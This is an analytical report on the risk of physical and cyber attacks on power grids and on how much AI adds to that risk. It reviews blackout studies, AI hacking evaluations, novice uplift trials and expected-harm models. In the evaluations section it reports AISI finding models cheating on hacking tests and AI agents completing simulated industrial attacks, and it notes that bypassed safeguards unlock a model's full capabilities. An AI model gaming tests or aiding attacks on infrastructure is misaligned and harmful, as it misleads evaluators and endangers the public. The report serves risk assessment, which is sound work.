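Older studies of physical attacks reached more alarming conclusions about what small groups could do. The National Research Council's *Terrorism and the Electric Power Delivery System* (2012) found that "a small number of well-informed attackers" could severely damage the system that carries electricity to customers. A carefully planned attack could leave large regions without power from the main grid for weeks or months, and in the worst conditions, hundreds or thousands of people could die. The committee included engineering professors and current and former utility executives.

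The committee finished the report in 2007, but the Department of Homeland Security, which had paid for it, classified all of it. The department cleared it for release in 2012 after the council asked for a new review, according to the National Academies' *Electric Power Grid 'Inherently Vulnerable' to Terrorist Attacks* (2012). That announcement, published about two weeks after Hurricane Sandy cut power to millions of people, warned that terrorists could do much more damage to the grid than such a storm.

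The committee based its cost estimate of hundreds of billions of dollars on an argument, not a simulation. It reasoned that past blackouts had been very expensive, that a planned attack could cause a wider and longer one, and that it was therefore "no stretch of the imagination" to expect costs on that scale. This is a reasonable argument about what is possible, but the estimate can't be used as the damage factor in a calculation of expected harm because it comes without a probability.

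The phrase "well-informed" means that the report is about a small group with specialist knowledge, not a low-resource one. The Congressional Research Service's *Physical Security of the U.S. Power Grid* (2015) similarly said that the most serious attacks could require some sophistication and information about how the grid operates. It concluded that the actual risk remained an open question.

For the physical attacks that the council had in mind, a dangerous group would differ from an ordinary one largely in what it knew, so an AI adviser could make an ordinary group more dangerous if it reliably supplied that knowledge. Advice alone would help much less with the cyberattack that GovAI studied, and AI agents would be the greater concern there.

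The council was much less worried about cyberattacks, which it judged unlikely to cause long outages. The record since then fits that judgment. Its main recommendations were to limit how far failures spread, keep more spare equipment and plan for hospitals and other essential services to function during a blackout. It also discussed going beyond the N-1 rule so that the grid could survive two related losses at once, though it acknowledged that this would usually cost more. These measures would also help after a storm, so they may be worth paying for even if an attack is unlikely.

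### The 2014 dispute over a national blackout

On 13 March 2014 the Wall Street Journal described an unpublished study by the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates the US grid. According to WGBH's (2014) summary of the story, saboteurs could black out the entire country for months by disabling a very small number of its 55,000 substations.

Jon Wellinghoff, then FERC's chairman, had ordered the work in early 2013, before the attack on the Metcalf substation that many people later associated with it. FERC's *Second Set of Responses of the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission*, which answers questions from Senator Lisa Murkowski, describes two slide presentations of the study; there was no long published report. Staff gave the first presentation to Wellinghoff on 20 March, within about two months of starting the work. The team considered no other method of analysis. Murkowski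 also asked why an internal summary email that the newspaper had seen was "significantly more dramatic" than the study itself.

Officials at the Department of Energy reviewed the work in August 2014 to decide whether it should be secret. They wrote that it relied on "highly unlikely assumptions", including that every safety system meant to prevent such a collapse would fail and that the lost substations could not be restored. Even under those assumptions, they said, the grid would break up into "islands of power" rather than go dark everywhere. An island is a section that has separated from the rest of the grid and balances its own supply and demand, so some people in it still have electricity. The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Review of Controls for Protecting Nonpublic Information* (2015) concluded that FERC's staff had in effect discredited their own analysis, leaving it "of questionable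 value".

The assumption about repairs is especially important because it largely determines how long a blackout lasts in a study. A simulation of electricity flows can show which areas lose power in the minutes after a failure, but predicting whether they stay dark for months also requires an estimate of how quickly engineers can repair equipment or find a way around it. If the study assumes they can do neither, its prediction of a long blackout follows from that assumption.

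But the criticism has weaknesses too. The inspector general was investigating how FERC had handled sensitive information, and neither he nor the reviewers appear to have run a better simulation. The reviewers also relied partly on FERC's staff, who by then were describing the scenarios as "hypothetical", though some staff members had earlier said the presentations showed potentially devastating effects. FERC had a reason to play the study down, because having shared classified information with industry would have been embarrassing. Two experts at the department first thought the material might be classified, but changed their minds after FERC gave them more information.

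When asked about the claim that attacks on a few substations couldn't bring down the grid, Wellinghoff replied, "I challenge that" (Kuckro, 2015, *FERC moving to protect 'sensitive' information on the grid*). He said he had shared the results so that companies would improve their security. Cheryl LaFleur, who chaired FERC after him, thought such studies should not be made public.

Officials could call the study both too dangerous to publish and too unrealistic to believe without contradicting themselves, because information that couldn't help anyone black out the whole country might still help someone black out a city. The Congressional Research Service thought the review appeared to discredit FERC's analysis, but noted that most analysts accepted that severe regional blackouts, if not national ones, might be technically possible. As of 2015, no American region had lost several of its most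 important pieces of equipment at once, so nobody could check either side's claims against experience.

### Simple networks and electrical models

Academics have had a related argument about how to model a grid. Some, many of them physicists and network scientists, treat it as a set of points joined by lines, then remove some points and measure how well connected the rest remain. In more elaborate versions, each point has a limited capacity, and when one fails, its load shifts to others, which may then fail too. Engineers more often use models that calculate how electricity would flow through the grid.

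The difference matters because electricity spreads over all the available paths according to physical laws. As the National Research Council explains, operators can't simply send it along whichever lines they choose. A failure can therefore overload a line far away, or leave a town connected to the grid but without enough power.

Estimates of the damage from the same failure can differ widely depending on what the model includes, as an invented example shows. Three identical lines supply a city that uses 90 units of electricity, and each line can safely carry 40. One line fails. In a model that only checks connections, this does no harm, because two lines still reach the city. In a model that calculates flows, each remaining line carries 45 units, five too many. If operators respond in time, they can cut the city's use by 10 units, leaving about 11 per cent of demand unmet. If they don't,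 both lines may shut down and black out the whole city. Operators who follow the N-1 rule would not let the lines get so close to their limits, so a model that leaves out this precaution would exaggerate the danger.

In 2010 the engineers Paul Hines, Eduardo Cotilla-Sanchez and Seth Blumsack compared measures of connection with simulated blackouts on 40 areas of the grid in the eastern United States. The two showed some similar general trends but were only mildly related for individual failures. The engineers concluded that relying on connections alone can be misleading.

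In March 2010 a defence analyst told a House committee that Chinese researchers had published a paper on how to make the American grid collapse. The paper used a simple network model, and other scientists replied that such work didn't identify real equipment and could not serve as a practical plan. A paper about the mathematics of networks can be mistaken for instructions for causing a national blackout, and a chatbot that summarised it for a would-be attacker could easily pass on that mistake.

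Simple models are still useful because they need less data, so researchers can run them thousands of times to study general questions, such as why a few failures spread much further than the rest. Realistic electrical models need detailed information that utilities and governments keep confidential for good reason, so outsiders have difficulty checking the results.

Models that calculate electrical flows can still give unrealistic results. FERC's study calculated these flows, and critics objected to its assumptions about safety systems and repairs. Engineers can test their models against past blackouts, but they have many records of small failures and very few of large ones, so the models are least reliable for the disasters that matter most to an estimate of expected harm.

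## Tests and models that put numbers on AI's contribution

Blackout studies estimate how much damage an attack would do, whoever carries it out. To work out AI's share of the risk, researchers also need to know how much AI changes the number of attempts and their chance of success. Companies and a government institute have tested how well AI can plan and carry out attacks on industrial systems, and another group has used AI's scores on hacking tests to estimate yearly losses. None of them has compared low-resource attackers with and without AI.

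### Ten models and 2,520 attack plans

In October 2026 the security company Frenos released a test of how well ten AI models could plan attacks on industrial systems, such as the software that monitors water treatment. Sabin reports in *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems* (2026) that Frenos ran nearly 17,000 tests, 2,520 of which asked for a complete plan. The models received information about possible targets and had to work out how to achieve a given objective.

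| Models | Attempts that produced a successful plan |
|---|---|
| Three highest-scoring models | About 90% |
| Best foreign open-weight model | 36.2% |
| Three models that Frenos considered to be at the frontier | 17.9% to 31.9% |
| Best US open-weight model | 5.2% |

If Frenos divided the attempts evenly, each model made about 250, so luck can't explain gaps this wide. But many of the attempts may have repeated the same few scenarios. If so, the scores are a weaker guide to how a model would do on a new scenario.

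Three models that Frenos classed as frontier did worse than a model anyone can download. They may have been less capable at the task, or their safeguards may have made them refuse. The difference matters because someone who gets past a model's safeguards can use its full capabilities. Frenos has not named the models, so outsiders can't tell which explanation is right.

Frenos scored plans rather than actual attacks, so a plan that passed could still fail at a real utility. The models also started with information that a real attacker would have to find. But Frenos co-founder Harry Thomas told Sabin that the researchers used a fairly simple setup and that better tools could have raised the scores.

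Even a model that usually fails could be useful to someone who keeps asking. With a success rate of 36.2 per cent, three independent attempts would produce at least one successful plan about 74 per cent of the time. A novice might not be able to tell which of the three plans was right. An experienced engineer might be able to, but would need the help less. The test had no human participants, so it can't show how much either would gain.

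Frenos sells software that analyses whether attackers could get into industrial networks, according to a company announcement in CIO Influence. It therefore gains when utilities worry about AI. That doesn't make the results wrong, but it is a good reason for someone else to repeat the test with named models.

### Attacks on simulated industrial networks

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has models carry out attacks on simulated networks instead of only planning them. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* describes the two networks, one imitating a company's office systems and the other an industrial control system. AISI tested seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026, and none completed the industrial attack.

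In April 2026, an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview also failed to complete the industrial attack, though AISI cautioned that this did not necessarily show the model was bad at attacking operational technology. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version completed the industrial attack in three of ten attempts and the office attack in six. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the office attack in three of ten attempts.

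The model succeeded in three of ten attempts, a sample so small that its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent. The result still matters because no model had managed the attack before. It also seems to be the latest published score on the industrial network, although developers have released newer models since.

Both networks are small and undefended, and the AI starts with access that a real attacker would first have to gain. No staff monitor the networks, and the AI isn't penalised for setting off alarms. The Monterrey attacker also had access to an office network and help from an AI, but never reached the controls. AISI acknowledges that its results don't show how well models would do against defended, real-world systems, and plans to add active defences to its tests.

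The scores can be too high or too low. In July 2026 AISI reported finding cheating in all its tests of hacking ability. A model that finds a shortcut to the answer can get credit for a skill it doesn't have. AISI also found that models score higher with more computing power, so a test with a tight limit can understate what a patient attacker would get.

Booz Allen, an American consulting firm, reported a more striking result in October 2026. According to *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026), AI models met every objective in eight scenarios in the firm's isolated laboratory and moved physical equipment. This is strong evidence that AI can do more than write about industrial systems, but the perfect score also suggests that the scenarios were too easy to show the models' limits. Booz Allen, like Frenos, sells security services.

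### How soon the same abilities reach everyone

A provider's monitoring and bans don't apply to someone who runs an open-weight model, so a low-resource attacker's options depend partly on how far such models lag behind the best closed ones. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the best open-weight models four to seven months behind the best closed models at hacking. For models released during most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

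If that gap had held, an open-weight model as capable as April's Mythos Preview would have appeared between August and November 2026. AISI warned against assuming this, because Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were unusually large advances. Other results suggest open-weight models remained well behind. NIST, the US standards agency, found that the open-weight Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average in AISI's simulated office attack, while the leading American models reached step 28.5. In Frenos's October test, the best open-weight model succeeded less than half as often as the top three models.

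Cost is unlikely to stop a low-resource attacker. AISI paid roughly $85 for each full-length attempt at the office attack with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, both closed models. It estimated $46 for GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model it had tested. An amateur on RAND's scale has up to $1,000 for an operation, enough for 11 attempts even at the higher price.

Measurements of AI's abilities also go out of date quickly. AISI measures hacking tasks by how long they would take a human expert, and estimates the longest task that a model can complete 80 per cent of the time. In February 2026 it calculated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, or increased almost sixfold per year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded this trend. They did so well on the longest tasks, which take experts up to 12 hours, that AISI can no longer measure their limits precisely.

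### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

In all these tests the AI works alone, whereas a controlled uplift trial measures how much AI helps people. Researchers randomly assign volunteers to do the same task with or without AI, and graders who don't know which volunteers had AI judge the results. Random assignment makes the two groups similar on average in skill and motivation, so a difference too large to be explained by chance is probably due to the AI.

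*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a large trial in which 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks in the summer of 2025 to complete tasks modelled on making a virus from its genetic sequence. One group could use the internet but not AI. The other could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally screen for dangerous requests.

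AI made no clear difference to how many people completed the core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI completed them (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent).

The leading models had beaten experts on written biology tests, so this result shows that a good answer can leave a person far from finishing an experiment. A model can describe a technique, but the person still has to carry it out by hand and notice when something looks wrong. People with AI placed their first orders sooner, but they were no more likely to order the right materials because the models often suggested the wrong ones. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful source.

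Over the weeks, people with AI grew less convinced that it was helping them, while those without it increasingly believed it would have helped. If would-be attackers also overestimate AI's help, more of them could attempt attacks without being more likely to succeed.

Some of the trial's results suggest that AI helped, though. People with AI were ahead at 21 of the 22 stages that the researchers tracked, and they succeeded at one task, growing cells, about six days sooner. Combining the results for all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean that AI made success less likely, to 2.62.

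The trial was also too small to detect a moderate effect on how many people finished. If 5 per cent of novices succeed without AI, a trial with about 76 people in each group has a good chance of detecting a rise to 20 per cent with AI. Researchers would need more than 400 people in each group to have the same chance of detecting a rise to 10 per cent. A trial of this size could therefore fail to detect that AI had doubled the number of novices who succeed.

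Novices benefited much more when the whole task was on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) describes the study of 57 novices in which accuracy rose about fourfold. Ten answered written questions, and the other 47, who could already program, did coding tasks.

Physical attacks on a grid resemble the laboratory trial because both require manual work. But about 19 in 20 of the laboratory novices failed, while the burglars in Washington and Oregon usually managed to cut the power, so AI had less room to improve the burglars' results. Hacking is more like the computer study, and an AI agent can do much of the work itself. The laboratory trial is therefore weak evidence that AI would add little to attacks on control systems.

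### The missing trial for infrastructure

No published trial appears to have compared people with and without AI in an attack on a power or water system, even a simulated one. The closest studies are about hacking in general, and most have weaker designs than the laboratory trial.

*CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024) describes a study of 62 Meta employees, half of them experienced hackers. Each spent an hour on a hacking exercise with a search engine, then another hour with both the search engine and Meta's Llama 3 model. Because the hour without AI always came first, practice could explain any improvement in the second hour, while fatigue or harder problems could hide one. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (Schachner, 2026) follows one student with no hacking experience who used AI agents in exercises from hacking competitions. This case study can show how a beginner learns with AI, but not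 how the student would have done without it.

Researchers could run a proper trial without a real utility by randomly assigning novices to work with or without AI on a closed, simulated industrial network like AISI's, with staff playing the defenders. They would have to choose volunteers carefully, because the trial would let people practise attacks, and they might have to keep some results secret. The trial would also be expensive, because at the success rates in the earlier example, detecting a doubling would take more than 800 volunteers.

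The results of such a trial would also go out of date quickly. The laboratory trial ended in August 2025, and its results came out in February 2026, after developers had released better models. Agents also make the comparison less informative. If an agent can complete the whole attack alone, a novice who only starts it will score as well as an expert, and the trial will mostly measure the agent's ability.

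### From test scores to yearly losses

Murray and colleagues had no trials to draw on, so they had to use expert judgement to estimate real losses from AI's test scores. Their December 2025 risk model estimates the factors in the formula for expected harm separately for each of nine kinds of cyberattack.

The researchers first estimated a baseline from records of past attacks. Then they took two public tests of hacking ability, Cybench and BountyBench, and ordered tasks from each by difficulty. They asked cybersecurity experts to imagine attackers whose AI could solve every task up to a given difficulty, and to estimate how many such attackers there would be, how often each would try, how often they would succeed and how much damage they would do. The experts gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay between those two. The experts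 then discussed their answers and estimated everything again.

To combine the estimates, a computer picked an expert at random, drew a value for each factor from the range that expert considered plausible, and multiplied the values to get a yearly loss. Repeating this many times produced a spread of possible losses. The increase in risk is the average loss with AI divided by the average loss without it.

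With the AI of late 2025, risk rose in seven of the nine scenarios. It rose further with a hypothetical AI that could reliably solve every task in both tests. The largest increase from late-2025 AI was in phishing (tricking people with false messages) by amateurs. Models were already good at writing personalized emails, so a person with few skills could make full use of their help.

Both infrastructure scenarios were among the seven, but they involve operations on the fourth row of RAND's scale, with about 100 people and a budget of up to $10 million, rather than low-resource attackers. The estimates for large facilities were based on the assumption that 2025 AI could not yet help even these attackers much with the hardest technical work.

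Murray and colleagues ruled out amateur attacks on infrastructure as unrealistic, but their method would have struggled to include them anyway, because it copes badly with attacks that don't yet happen. If the baseline is zero attempts a year, multiplying it by any amount still gives zero. To include amateurs, they would have to estimate from nothing how many might start trying, which is a different problem from estimating how much an existing number might grow. A utility worried about low-resource attackers most needs to know how many might start.

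### How much of the model is judgement

Human experts made the estimates for only one of the nine scenarios, ransomware attacks on small businesses. (Ransomware locks a victim's files until the victim pays.) Murray and colleagues approached 43 experts, and nine agreed to take part. For the other eight scenarios, including the two on infrastructure, the researchers used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to simulate five experts. One human expert checked the simulated answers for anything implausible.

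Both the human experts and Claude estimated the ransomware scenario, so their estimates can be compared. Claude's probabilities differed from the experts' by less than 6 per cent on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the amount of damage, were up to 70 per cent lower. These differences multiply, and the experts' estimate of the increase in total risk was in some cases more than ten times as large as Claude's. If the same gap exists for infrastructure, the model could greatly understate the danger there. The experts may instead have been too pessimistic, and no record of real outcomes exists to check either set of estimates.

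The human experts were inconsistent too. One expert's value for attackers with AI was a third of the baseline for attackers without it, apparently because the expert overlooked the baseline. Another gave the same estimate no matter how capable the AI was.

In two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware against large companies, estimated risk fell when attackers used the AI of 2025. Part of the drop came from Claude's estimates that AI tools would mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. The rest was a side effect of how uncertainty was expressed in the estimates. For example, if the baseline loss is $1 million nine times out of ten and $100 million the tenth time, the average is $10.9 million. If an estimator then puts the loss with AI at $2 million and leaves out the rare $100 million loss, the typical loss doubles but the average falls by more than 80 per cent.

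The model also assumes that attackers can use the AI's full capabilities without being stopped by safeguards, and that defenders don't improve their security in response. Both assumptions raise the estimated risk. The model's age lowers it, because its "state of the art" is the AI of October 2025. If AISI's doubling time of 4.7 months held for the next year, models could complete hacking tasks almost six times as long by October 2026.

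Murray and colleagues call their results illustrative and advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers. The model is more useful for finding where people disagree. Two people who disagree about the risk AI poses to water utilities can compare their estimates for each factor, and may find that they agree on an attack's chance of success but not on how many people want to attack.

### A worked example

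The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that, without AI, low-resource attackers make ten attempts a year on a country's power and water systems, 20 per cent succeed, and each success causes $5 million in damage. Expected harm is then $10 million a year.

| What AI changes | Calculation | Expected yearly harm | Added by AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 × 20% × $5 million | $10 million | None |
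| Success rises to 25% | 10 × 25% × $5 million | $12.5 million | $2.5 million |
| Attempts rise to 15 | 15 × 20% × $5 million | $15 million | $5 million |
| Both of these | 15 × 25% × $5 million | $18.75 million | $8.75 million |
| AI creates a 0.1% yearly chance of a $10 billion event | $10 million + (0.1% × $10 billion) | $20 million | $10 million |

Persuading five more people to try an attack does twice as much harm here as making all ten existing attackers more skilled, provided the newcomers are as capable as the rest. If each newcomer had only a one-in-ten chance of success, they would add $2.5 million in harm, the same as the improvement in skill. Most tests of AI measure skill and not how many more people try, which could easily matter as much.

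This calculation counts failed attempts as harmless, which slightly understates the harm. Sabin points out that unexpected commands can disrupt industrial equipment, so even a failed attack might interrupt a service.

The rare event adds more than the other two changes combined, though it would probably not happen in anyone's lifetime. Losses on that scale have happened before. In Transformer's *AI cyberrisk might be a bit overhyped*, John Halstead of the Centre for the Governance of AI says the NotPetya attack caused $10 billion in damage and was potentially the most expensive cyberattack in history. The American and British governments blamed Russia's military for NotPetya, so it is not evidence that a low-resource attacker could do the same. Halstead also says very large cyberattacks usually cost hundreds of millions of dollars. A $300 million event with the same 0.1 per cent chance would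 add only $300,000 a year.

The probability matters just as much, and nobody knows it. The $10 billion event adds $1 million a year to expected losses if its annual chance is 0.01 per cent, which makes it the least important change in the table, but at 1 per cent it adds $100 million and far outweighs the other changes. A $100 billion blackout of the kind GovAI studied would add $10 million even at a 0.01 per cent chance. None of the tests or trials so far can distinguish between probabilities this small.

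An estimate should also attribute to AI only the risk that AI adds. If skilled groups already had a 0.1 per cent chance of causing such an event and AI raised it to 0.15 per cent, AI's share would be $5 million a year, not $15 million.

### Federal risk assessments without probabilities

An October 2023 executive order required US federal agencies to assess the risks AI poses to critical infrastructure, including attackers' use of AI and the flaws that utilities might introduce by using AI themselves. The agencies submitted their first assessments by January 2024, and GAO reviewed 17 of them.

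GAO reported in December 2024 that none of the agencies' 17 AI risk assessments measured risk by both how much harm an event would do and how likely it was. Most did not fully identify the potential risks, including their likelihood. Without a measure of risk, the agencies couldn't fully match their protective measures to the dangers that most needed them.

The agencies had some excuse, because they had only 90 days and the Department of Homeland Security's instructions did not fully cover what GAO was looking for. A revised template in August 2024 still did not fully address likelihood. The evidence was also poor, since by then no one had run a trial or published a risk model for infrastructure. GAO itself did not estimate the probability of an attack when it tested four chatbots two years later.

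But an agency can do better with a rough probability than with none. It could publish a low, middle and high figure for each factor, with its reasons. Readers could then see whether the case for an expensive protection depends on frequent small attacks or on one very unlikely disaster, and the agency could revise its figures when better evidence arrived.

GAO recommended that the department quickly update its guidance, and the department agreed. But in March 2025 a new executive order led the department to pause related work while the government reviewed its infrastructure policy. As of February 2026 the recommendation was still open, and the department expected to carry it out by 31 March 2027, more than three years after the agencies handed in their first assessments.
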